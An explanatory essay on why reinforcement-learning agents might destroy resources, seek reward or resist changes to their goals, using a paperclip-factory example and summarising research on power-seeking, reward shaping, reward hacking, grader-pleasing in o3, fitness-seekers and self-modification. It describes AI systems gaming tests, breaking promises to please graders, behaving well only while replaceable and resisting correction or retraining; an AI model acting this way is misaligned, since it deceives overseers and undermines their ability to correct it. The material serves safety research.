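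Thorstad also questions whether the shuffles are relevant to any particular agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down, even though most shuffles of those numbers would have it do something else. The shuffles would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead, but Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent agent with reasonable training. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit a crime.

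I think this is a persuasive argument against using the count to predict what a trained agent will do. It is even stronger when the reward function is known, because we can then work out the returns directly instead of averaging over the function's shuffles.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of the claim. Tarsney drops the assumption that the agent adds up rewards over time, and considers agents with randomly drawn preferences over final outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and something more. With a little idealisation, survival fits this description, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one future, which a surviving agent could also bring about by doing nothing.

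Whether holding back fits the description depends on how long the furnace is available. If it will still be there tomorrow, an agent that holds back can melt the machines later and loses almost nothing by waiting. If the offer lasts only one step, the agent must give up either the 50 quick paperclips or the factory. Neither choice keeps open everything the other does, so the result does not apply.

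Tarsney proves that gaps like this are unavoidable, because no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what randomly drawn agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent choose any one outcome to rule out and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving 1 in 12 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first option, which guarantees a good result instead of an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9.

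According to Tarsney, the tendency to seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a world of many competing powers, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. An agent that still has to buy its wire is far from absolute power, so the tendency may not predict much about what it will do.

### Penalise the destruction

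If the designers know the reward function favours melting, they can add a penalty. The threshold from the previous section gives its size. The penalty has to exceed the one-off reward minus the discounted production that the agent would miss. If the agent can build a better factory, the penalty also has to cover the gain from that. For a one-off reward of 50, it must exceed these amounts:

| After melting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
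|---|---|---|---|
| Factory never reopens | 40 | none needed | none needed |
| Same factory reopens at step 50 | 40.1 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| Factory making 3 per step opens at step 50 | 40.2 | 131.5 | 1,904 |

A more patient agent needs a smaller penalty to deter it if it can at best get its old factory back. But if it can build a better one, the penalty needed grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, because the gain goes on forever and the penalty comes once. A penalty that designers tested on an impatient agent could therefore fail on a patient one.

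A penalty on every step while the original factory is missing scales better than a one-time penalty. A penalty of 2 per step deters the agents at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 from building the factory that makes 3, but it would not deter a very patient agent from building one that makes 10. To set either kind of penalty, the designers have to know the best thing the agent could do with the metal, and a capable agent may think of something they haven't. The per-step penalty also has to continue after the agent is gone, or an agent whose computer goes into the furnace will escape it.

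A penalty for destruction does not stop the agent from risking it either. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 for breaking the line lowers the highest risk the agent will accept to run at double speed from about 1% per step to about 0.09%. If the actual risk is 0.05% per step, the agent still runs at double speed and will almost certainly destroy the line eventually, after 2,000 steps on average.

The reward function also has to detect the destruction. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A factory agent might similarly sell the machines, let them rust, or melt them a piece at a time if the designers' sensors don't register that as destruction. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an alignment forum Q&A, claims that nobody knows how to write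 a function about the real world that would lead to good outcomes if a system ruthlessly maximised it. Designers can do better than that for one furnace in one factory, but the task gets harder as the number of things the agent could wreck grows.

### Reward the agent for keeping its supplies

The designers could instead reward the agent for keeping the machines it needs. At γ = 0.9, the agent no longer prefers the furnace if it gets slightly more than 4 per step for as long as the machines exist, on top of 1 per paperclip. But it now gets more reward for having the machines than for making paperclips. If running the machines carries more than about a 2.4% risk per step of breaking them for good, the agent does better to leave them idle forever and collect the reward for keeping them.

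Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how far this can go. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", and it fits a factory that ships its paperclips in large batches:

- While the agent waits for wire, its reward is 0. If it chooses to move, the wire arrives with a small probability at each step.
- While it holds the wire, its reward is −1 per step, for storage. It can stay there or turn the wire into a batch.
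- Shipping the batch brings a large reward, after which the agent goes back to waiting.

Suppose the wire arrives with a probability of 1 in 100 per step and a batch is worth 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average reward the agent can get. It gets the lowest, −1 per step, by holding the wire forever.

Now suppose the designers, knowing that paperclips require wire, replace the −1 with a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for a batch. A full round now earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Holding the wire earns 5 at every step, so the agent fills its store once and never makes another paperclip. Even a reward of 1 would have this effect. The agent preserves its supplies but does as badly as possible by the designers' original measure.

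In this case, a more far-sighted agent behaves worse. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that maximises its average reward, but the comparison also works with discounting. With the reward of 5 for holding wire, an agent at γ = 0.9 values staying put forever at 50 and shipping whenever it can at about 102, so it ships. At γ = 0.99, staying put is worth 500 and shipping about 203, so the agent hoards, because it gives more weight to the long wait for the next delivery.

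Designers can end up with such a reward without writing it by hand. In a common training method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function that explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. But someone may prefer a clip that ends with a full store of wire because they expect paperclips to follow. The algorithm then assigns the reward to the wire. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the algorithm has unlimited data, the learned reward for each state matches the state's value, apart from a constant. With wire arriving 1 time in 100, an agent that maximises this learned reward hoards wire whenever a batch is worth more than about 1.01.

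Their theorem about hoarding covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that normally leads to them. The factory that makes one paperclip per step doesn't fit, because making a paperclip now doesn't delay the next one. A factory that waits months for a shipment of wire fits much better.

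### Give the reward back when the supplies go

Designers can reward an agent for having supplies without tempting it to hoard them, if they take the reward back when the supplies go. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to do this in 1999, in a method known as potential-based shaping. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, they add to its reward

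γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless run, all but one term of the additions cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the first step's γΦ(s₁). Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the additions don't change which policy is best.

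In the batch factory, suppose holding wire has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 5 when the wire arrives, gains nothing extra while holding it, and loses 5 when it uses the wire. Hoarding no longer earns extra reward, but the agent still gets an early signal that fetching wire was a good move. Designers use shaping mainly for such signals, which can make learning much faster.

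The same property makes shaping useless as a deterrent. If the running factory has a potential of 20 and the melted one has a potential of 0, shaping subtracts 20 from the reward for melting the machines. But at γ = 0.9, it also subtracts 2 from the reward for each step of running the line, which totals 20 after discounting. The return from holding back falls from 10 to −10 and the return from melting falls from 50 to 30, so the agent still melts the machines. An ordinary penalty changes the agent's choice only because it applies to melting and not to running.

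In a task with a time limit, the additions cancel only if the potential is 0 after the last step. Suppose the episode has 200 steps and no discounting, and the software leaves a potential of 60 on a factory that is still standing at the end. On the last step, sparing the factory is worth 61 and melting it is worth 50, so the agent spares it, and the best policy has changed. That may be welcome, but it happens only because the software doesn't set the final potential to 0. If that were corrected, the agent would melt the factory again.

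The potential can also compensate for an agent's steep discounting. Suppose the designers calculate each state's value at γ = 0.99 and use it as the potential, with 100 for the running factory and 0 for the melted one. They also use 0.99 in the shaping formula, even if the agent discounts more steeply. Running the line for a step now earns 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, and melting the machines earns 50 + 0 − 100 = −50. Even an agent that considers only its next reward will keep the factory running, because the potential already accounts for future rewards.

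Here the values are used as potentials and steer the agent correctly, unlike in Marklund and colleagues' example, where the same kind of numbers are used as plain rewards. But the designers have to know the values beforehand, and correct values do not always favour keeping the factory. If the agent could use the metal to open a factory at step 50 that makes 3 paperclips per step, the value of the running factory at γ = 0.99 would be 231.5, because melting it would be the best option. Running the line would then earn about −1.3 per step and melting it would earn 0, so with this shaping even the most short-sighted agent would melt the factory.

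## Find out what the trained agent pursues and can foresee

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows what melting the machines would do and pursues whatever the reward function rewards. Training doesn't guarantee either of these: the agent may misjudge what it would lose by using the furnace, and it may have learned to pursue something other than reward.

### An agent that has never lit the furnace

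A planner can work out what the furnace would do, but a model-free learner that has never lit it can judge the result only by what it resembles. Suppose such a learner, with γ = 0.99, has run many working factories but never seen a ruined one, and melting the machines now pays 40. The ruin has the same walls, floor and lights as a working factory, so the learner estimates its value at 100. It scores melting at 40 + 0.99 × 100 = 139 and holding back at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so it melts the machines. The true return from melting is 40. The error is larger for a more patient learner, because mistaking the ruin for a working factory adds 99 to the score for melting at γ = 0.99 but only 9 at γ = 0.9.

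Planners can go wrong in the same way, because many simulate a limited number of steps and use a value estimate for everything after that. Suppose the planner's model correctly predicts that a ruined factory makes no paperclips, but the estimate at the end of the simulation still values the ruined factory at 100. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead scores melting at 40 + 60.5 = 100.5 and lights the furnace, while one that looks 51 steps ahead scores it at 99.9 and holds back.

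The agent corrects its estimate through experience, but sometimes slowly. A common kind of learner moves its estimate for a state a small part of the way, say a tenth, towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the ruined factory the reward is 0 and the next state is the same ruin, so each step lowers the estimate by only a thousandth. The learner needs about 500 idle steps to lower the estimate from 100 to 60.6, where melting stops looking better than holding back. It has already destroyed the factory by then, so learning this way is practical only in a simulator, where developers can reset the factory.

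Cohen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers often consider only environments in which an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. For the real world, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. Exploration is then only as dangerous as the mentor's own behaviour, which helps if the mentor knows which actions cause irreversible harm.

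### What competence reveals about foresight

An agent's record can be evidence of foresight even when nobody can look inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one". Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to n sub-goals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that its choices then determine an approximate model of its environment. Their procedure gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The way it picks shows which one it treats as more likely to work, and enough of these choices pin down the underlying probabilities. If an action really leads to some state with probability P, the recovered model is wrong by at most

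√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If an agent handles goals with 101 sub-goals at least 90% as well as possible, its estimate of the probability of an outcome that happens half the time is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. If running the line at double speed has a 2% chance per step of breaking it for good, about twice the risk that an agent at γ = 0.99 should accept, the bound on the error is 2.1 points. That is larger than the risk itself, so the agent could be this competent and still treat double speed as perfectly safe. To guarantee an error below a tenth of a point, it would have to handle goals with about 44,000 sub-goals equally well. Competence is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands rare disasters, even though it is good evidence that the agent understands common events.

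Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about these probabilities from the choices of agents that are good only at reaching a state in the next step. An agent may fill each order well without knowing how the furnace would affect the next one.

The theorem also assumes that every state can lead to every other. A factory that never reopens breaks this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the case where foresight matters most. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to recover a model. But finding that information in an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent consults a model before it acts.

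There is direct evidence that at least one model-free agent consults internal plans when choosing its moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in world model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from its internal activity where it would step next and which way it would push each box. The readings formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent revised these routes before moving. In one case it dropped a shorter route that would not have worked and planned a longer one. When the researchers altered these plans, the agent's moves changed to match.

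So "model-free" describes how developers built and trained an agent, and a model-free agent may still be able to foresee the loss of its factory. But the Sokoban agent practiced for 250 million steps in a game where ruining a puzzle loses only one episode. An agent that runs a single real factory can't practice on its furnaces that way.

### What reward does to an agent

An agent that foresees the loss perfectly may still give it no weight, or more weight than the reward function does. In 2022 Alex Turner, who led the work on shuffled reward functions, argued that a trained agent does not, in general, try to get reward. He was writing about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's network so that actions become more likely when a high return follows them. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than giving the agent a goal.

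Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a bin is also attending to trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its ways of spotting and carrying trash.

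On this view, the agent's past use of the furnace matters more than the size of the reward for using it. Suppose the reward function gives a bonus of 100 for melting the machines, but the agent never melted any in training. No update has reinforced melting, so the agent may have no inclination to do it. An agent that often received the bonus in training may keep melting machines out of habit.

Real agents don't explore everything, and one that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself. Proofs that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return therefore don't carry over to real agents, though they seem to contradict Turner. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it, so a huge reward anywhere in the world eventually raises the value of every state from which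 the agent could reach it. Turner argues that if real learning worked like this, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force people to travel there and take it. An agent that has never lit the factory's furnace hasn't learned to want the 50 paperclips, which is good for the factory, but it also hasn't learned what it would lose by lighting the furnace.

Others object that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, Turner answers, and produced people who mostly want other things. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies it. If every paperclip came from a running machine, training selected for keeping machines running just as strongly as for making paperclips. An agent that came to value running machines for their own sake would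 refuse the furnace at any price, including prices at which melting would yield more paperclips. (Turner also argued that an agent would leave its own reward button alone, which is a matter of whether it protects its goals.)

### Can training produce an agent that wants reward?

Turner's critics mostly accept that reward isn't an agent's goal by definition, and argue about how often it becomes one. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter gave the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as clear cases. These programs search through possible moves and favour those with the highest predicted return. A factory agent built this way would make the comparison in premise 3, and its choice would follow the reward function to the extent that its predictions were right.

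The pseudonymous writer gwern went further in the same thread, arguing that Turner's claim fails even for the model-free methods it was about. In gwern's example, the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing, until someone swaps them after training ends. A simple network keeps pulling the left lever, because training taught it only that action. A network with memory, trained through many such swaps and able to see its past rewards, abruptly changes levers after perhaps five failures. It does this although nobody is training it any longer, because it has learned to work out where the reward is. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) had described how this can happen in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the connections in a network, and a second, more efficient learning algorithm appears in the network's activity.

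Such a network can also learn to use signs. As gwern pointed out, if an input shows which lever gives a reward, the network can change its choice without first having a bad experience. An agent trained in many factories, some with labelled furnaces, might read the label on a new furnace and leave it alone, but it might equally read a notice about a bonus and melt the machines at once.

The evolution analogy also supports gwern's side. Evolution can't plan, but it produced people who plan several moves ahead to win at Go. Learning can also do the reverse and turn a planner's conclusions into a habit that takes little computation. An agent that once reasoned carefully about the furnace might later follow a rule without ever rechecking it, even after the reward or the factory changes.

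Another commenter, who had done research on dopamine and decision-making, expected reward to become the goal of any sufficiently smart agent that chooses by predicted reward. People are a difficult case for this view, because they sacrifice themselves for others and mostly say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. The commenter argued that people do pursue reward but estimate it badly, so the vivid thought of a grieving family outweighs years of simulated pleasure. That explanation could fit almost any behaviour, and the commenter admitted that the answer rested on theory. gwern's lever example is a stronger argument, because it shows a specific way in which training can produce an agent that looks for reward, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

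By 2025 Turner had dropped one of the original arguments, which was that an agent early in training wouldn't know about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen and other goals would take hold first. But a language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI systems and reward. It may therefore already be able to think "this answer will score well" when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen that thought like any other. Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a system will pursue reward directly, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one that does so reliably. To prove the prediction wrong, a system would have to choose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward more than 70% of the time, and also try to influence the reward signal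 itself.

### Cheating on the task

Language models often cheat on programming tasks. For example, a model asked to write a function that passes certain tests may store the expected answers instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2025 Turner argued that reward hacking doesn't prove a model wants reward, because the term covers both finding an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification and trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. Nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. When Anthropic gave a model gradually greater opportunities to cheat, ending with a chance to rewrite its own reward function, the model rewrote the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

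A model's stated reasons don't settle what it is pursuing either. "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be loose wording for doing well, a pattern picked up from texts about AI, a step towards some other goal, or a real desire for reward. The two kinds of cheating can also be hard to tell apart. A commenter objecting to Turner cited a case in which an AI told to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it returned zero.

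A factory agent that bends wire into useless shapes to inflate its paperclip count has shown that it will cheat. It may well melt the machines if that looks like a way to fill an order. But we can't tell from its cheating whether it would still melt them if the paperclip counter were switched off, or if it believed that its developers had cancelled the bonus. To find out, someone has to change what the agent believes about its reward and watch what it does.

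### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measures how strongly a language model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's work. Telling the model what the grader wants is an unreliable way to measure this, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. One model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

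The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, written as if the new belief were true. The documents described what various parties preferred but never described how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

Teaching one belief at a time didn't work. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. Then

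grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the developer wants f

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that follows the developer.

The team applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three harmless choices of style, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew during training. The gap changed much less when the researchers set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law, so the model hadn't just become more suggestible. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

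A further experiment used a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
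|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three coding tests, it succeeded with the grader and leadership versions, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

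Two models that the team hadn't trained provided a better check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat by editing the tests they are supposed to pass. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a specific trick.

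These results qualify Turner's argument about cheating but don't overturn it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can cheat out of narrow habit without thinking about its grader, and that a reward-seeker can behave well. But training that rewarded cheating made both models more responsive to the grader. Turner's prediction requires a model to prefer reward to a finished task and to interfere with the reward signal, so breaking a promise in order to finish a task doesn't satisfy it.

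Whether an agent like the late checkpoint has a reason to use the furnace depends on what it believes its grader counts. If it believes the grader counts paperclips over the factory's whole life, it has a reason to spare the machines. If it believes the grader counts only today's output, it has a reason to melt them, however well it foresees tomorrow's loss and whatever its developers would prefer. Premise 1 is therefore true of this agent only while it believes its grader counts future output.

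The experiments don't show how such an agent would weigh a reward now against many later ones, because breaking the promise didn't reduce the model's later rewards. They also cover a single training run and mostly short tasks. In harder tasks the models sometimes failed to recall the beliefs they had learned, so a small gap may mean only that the models didn't recall what they had learned.

Reading a model's reasoning can't replace such tests, because the reasoning may leave out things the model is aware of. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

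### Which reward-seekers would melt the machines

Agents that all score well in training can still pursue different goals, and would treat the furnace differently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen, defines fitness-seekers as AI systems that pursue success in training or something close to it. One kind pursues reward on the current episode. Another, the influence-seeker, tries to get developers to keep and deploy it, even if it has to give up reward.

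Suppose melting the machines earns a reward of 150, with 50 for 50 paperclips and a bonus of 100. Rewards are not discounted, the agent gets one chance, and the developers replace any agent that takes it.

| What the agent pursues | 120 steps left | 1,000 steps left | 120 steps left, and nobody can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Melts | Holds back | Melts |
| Influence | Holds back | Holds back | May melt |
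| Paperclips | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

The influence-seeker and the agent that wants paperclips behave alike until the developers can no longer replace them. An observer who saw both refuse the furnace could conclude that neither was pursuing reward on the episode, but couldn't tell which one valued the factory.

Mallen describes an "honest test" that uses this difference. Developers truthfully offer an AI high reward for harmful behaviour in a sealed environment. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode. An influence-seeker should refuse to avoid being noticed. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and it stops being useful once developers train against the result. An agent punished for accepting may learn to distrust such offers, or training may favour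 agents that hide what they want.

The agent's choice also depends on how long the episode is and where the agent thinks it ends. In the table, a reward-seeker that expects 1,000 more steps spares the factory because running it yields more reward than melting it. But a longer horizon can endanger the people who run the factory. Mallen worries that an agent that counts its whole working life as one episode would have time to seize control of its reward.

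Some agents might care about a span even shorter than an episode. Mallen considers one that wants only the highest return for its current action. If all the reward arrives at the end of an episode, this agent normally behaves the same way as one that wants reward on the episode. But developers could add an overseer's approval to the return for each action, and withhold that approval when the agent lights the furnace. The agent would then have an immediate reason to hold back, without having to foresee anything.

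Real systems are unlikely to fit any of these descriptions exactly. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026), Mallen describes the misaligned behaviour of current AI systems as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like fitness-seeking. An agent with mixed motives might pursue reward while it thinks it is in training and follow its other goals once it is sure that it isn't. Its behaviour in a test factory would then be a poor guide to what it does in a real one.

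The o3 results also leave open why a model tries to please its grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the OpenAI and Apollo team, says current models probably want approval for its own sake, but that all the results fit either explanation. It proposes teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goals. In the factory, both copies would believe the grader rewards melting the machines, but only one would believe the grader could shut it down for refusing. If only that copy melted the machines, it would be giving up the factory to protect something it wanted more.

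## Judge acts that would change the agent's own goals

Melting the machines destroys the agent's means of serving its goal, but other actions can change the goal itself. Suppose the factory has a button that makes no paperclips but sends a large reward to the agent's learning system at every press. Pressing it damages no machines and doesn't reduce future reward, so the calculation used for the furnace gives the agent no reason to hold back.

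Alex Turner's argument that a trained agent would leave such a button alone builds on the view that reward strengthens whatever led to it and need not become the thing the agent wants. In the factory, the argument has five steps:

1. Training rewarded the agent for making paperclips, and it came to pursue paperclips.
2. The agent works out what the button does. Pressing it would bring reward, and the reward would reinforce the decision to press.
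3. It predicts that its future self would therefore spend more time at the button and less at the line.
4. It judges that future by what it wants now, and finds fewer paperclips in it.
5. It leaves the button alone.

The change in step 3 can be small. If one press moved 1% of the agent's later steps from the line to the button, the agent at γ = 0.99 would lose about one paperclip and gain none. Turner thinks people mostly avoid taking control of their own pleasure for the same reason. Someone who has come to care about their dogs can see that doing so would turn them into a person who wouldn't look after the dogs.

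Step 2 requires a lot of foresight. An agent that bumps into the button early in training, before it can predict the effect, gets the reward and becomes more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing would do to it. Even then, the agent may want to control the button to stop others from using it to change the agent's goals. If training has already produced an agent that wants reward, the conclusion of step 4 reverses and the agent presses the button.

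### Which function scores the future

Suppose the agent can rewrite its own reward function so that it receives 1,000 per step for leaving the line idle. At γ = 0.99, running the line is worth 100. After the rewrite, the agent would idle forever and make no paperclips. If it judges the rewrite by its present reward function, the rewrite is worth 0 and the agent holds back. If it judges by the new function, the rewrite is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.99) = 100,000 and the agent goes ahead. Both calculations use the same predicted future and the same discount factor. Making the agent more patient doesn't change either decision. At γ = 0.999, running the line is worth 1,000, while the rewrite is worth 0 by the present function and 1,000,000 by the new one.

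*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses this difference to define three types of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts later. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that if its goal changed, it would act on the new one.

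| Agent | Value of running the line | Value of rewriting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 100,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Holds back |

The hedonistic agent does best, by its own measure, if it adopts a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. In the paper's example, an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. After that, the agent has nothing to do except stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, it becomes a "survival agent" (the paper's term), whose only goal is to stay in operation, but it might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

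Even with a cap on reward, the hedonistic agent may still have a reason to rewrite its reward function. If no function can pay more than 1 per step, a factory that never fails already earns the maximum, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting. But if the line has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking for good, running it is worth about 91, while a function that always pays 1 is worth 100.

An ignorant agent has no incentive either to modify itself or to avoid doing so, so any small reward for self-modification is enough to make it go ahead. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as a case of self-modification. An ignorant rover would not take into account how the damage would affect its own decisions.

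Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself that it chooses will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that will not modify its utility function, but that agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem does not need this condition. Even a realistic agent that breaks ties at random makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster while acting the same way.

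### When the present function pays for the change

The software update from the beginning, which gives a reward of 50 and turns the agent into a maker of staples, tests the theorem's limits. If the update takes effect at once, a realistic agent makes the same calculation as for melting the machines, so it refuses at γ = 0.99 and accepts at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, it also accepts if the reward rises to 150 or if the update wears off after 50 steps. A realistic agent keeps its goal because doing so usually scores higher by that goal's own measure, and it will give up the goal for a large enough reward.

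*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the conditions under which the theorem holds. The agent must plan with a model, score future scenarios by its current utility function, and predict how a change would affect its later choices. The reward function must also not give reward for the change. Rewarding the agent for accepting a change violates this last condition, and the review warns that a reward function learned from data may violate it too.

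Many ordinary learning algorithms break the other two. A model-free learner has no separate record of how its old function would have valued staples. It adjusts its estimates to the rewards it receives, so after experiencing enough such updates it values accepting one at 50 + 100 = 150. Q-learning, a common method, can make a different error. It values each state by the best action available there, so it may value a future state as though the agent would choose the best action for paperclips, when the updated agent would choose staples.

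Realistic agents protect bad goals as firmly as good ones. If the designers meant to reward paperclips but wrote "staples", the agent resists the correction. An agent designed to learn its goal gradually from people has a reason to stop learning, since later learning will direct it away from what it wants now. A realistic agent may also remove its own tendency to explore. If designers make it try a useless action on 5% of steps, it makes about 95 paperclips instead of 100, so by its current estimates it would do better to delete the exploration routine, even if those estimates are wrong.

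In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman (2019) simulated agents that can reason about keeping their utility functions, and found that they suppress actions that would change those functions. Holtman then added a safety layer that counteracts the incentive to resist changes by authorised people, and proved that it works in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces. The agents acquired an incentive to protect important parts of the layer. In some experiments, language models have also acted in ways that would protect their existing values from retraining.

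One way to remove the agent's resistance to correction is to compensate it for the value it would lose. If it would lose 100 by its present function, a bonus of exactly 100 makes it indifferent. With 90 it still resists, and with 110 it has a reason to provoke the correction, so the designers need an accurate estimate of the value the agent assigns to its future.

### Letting people correct the goal

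In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) looked for designs that give an agent no reason to interfere with its reward function. Their test case is a grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the function they installed rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

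| How the agent scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for later changes of goal | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring later changes of goal | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
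| By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

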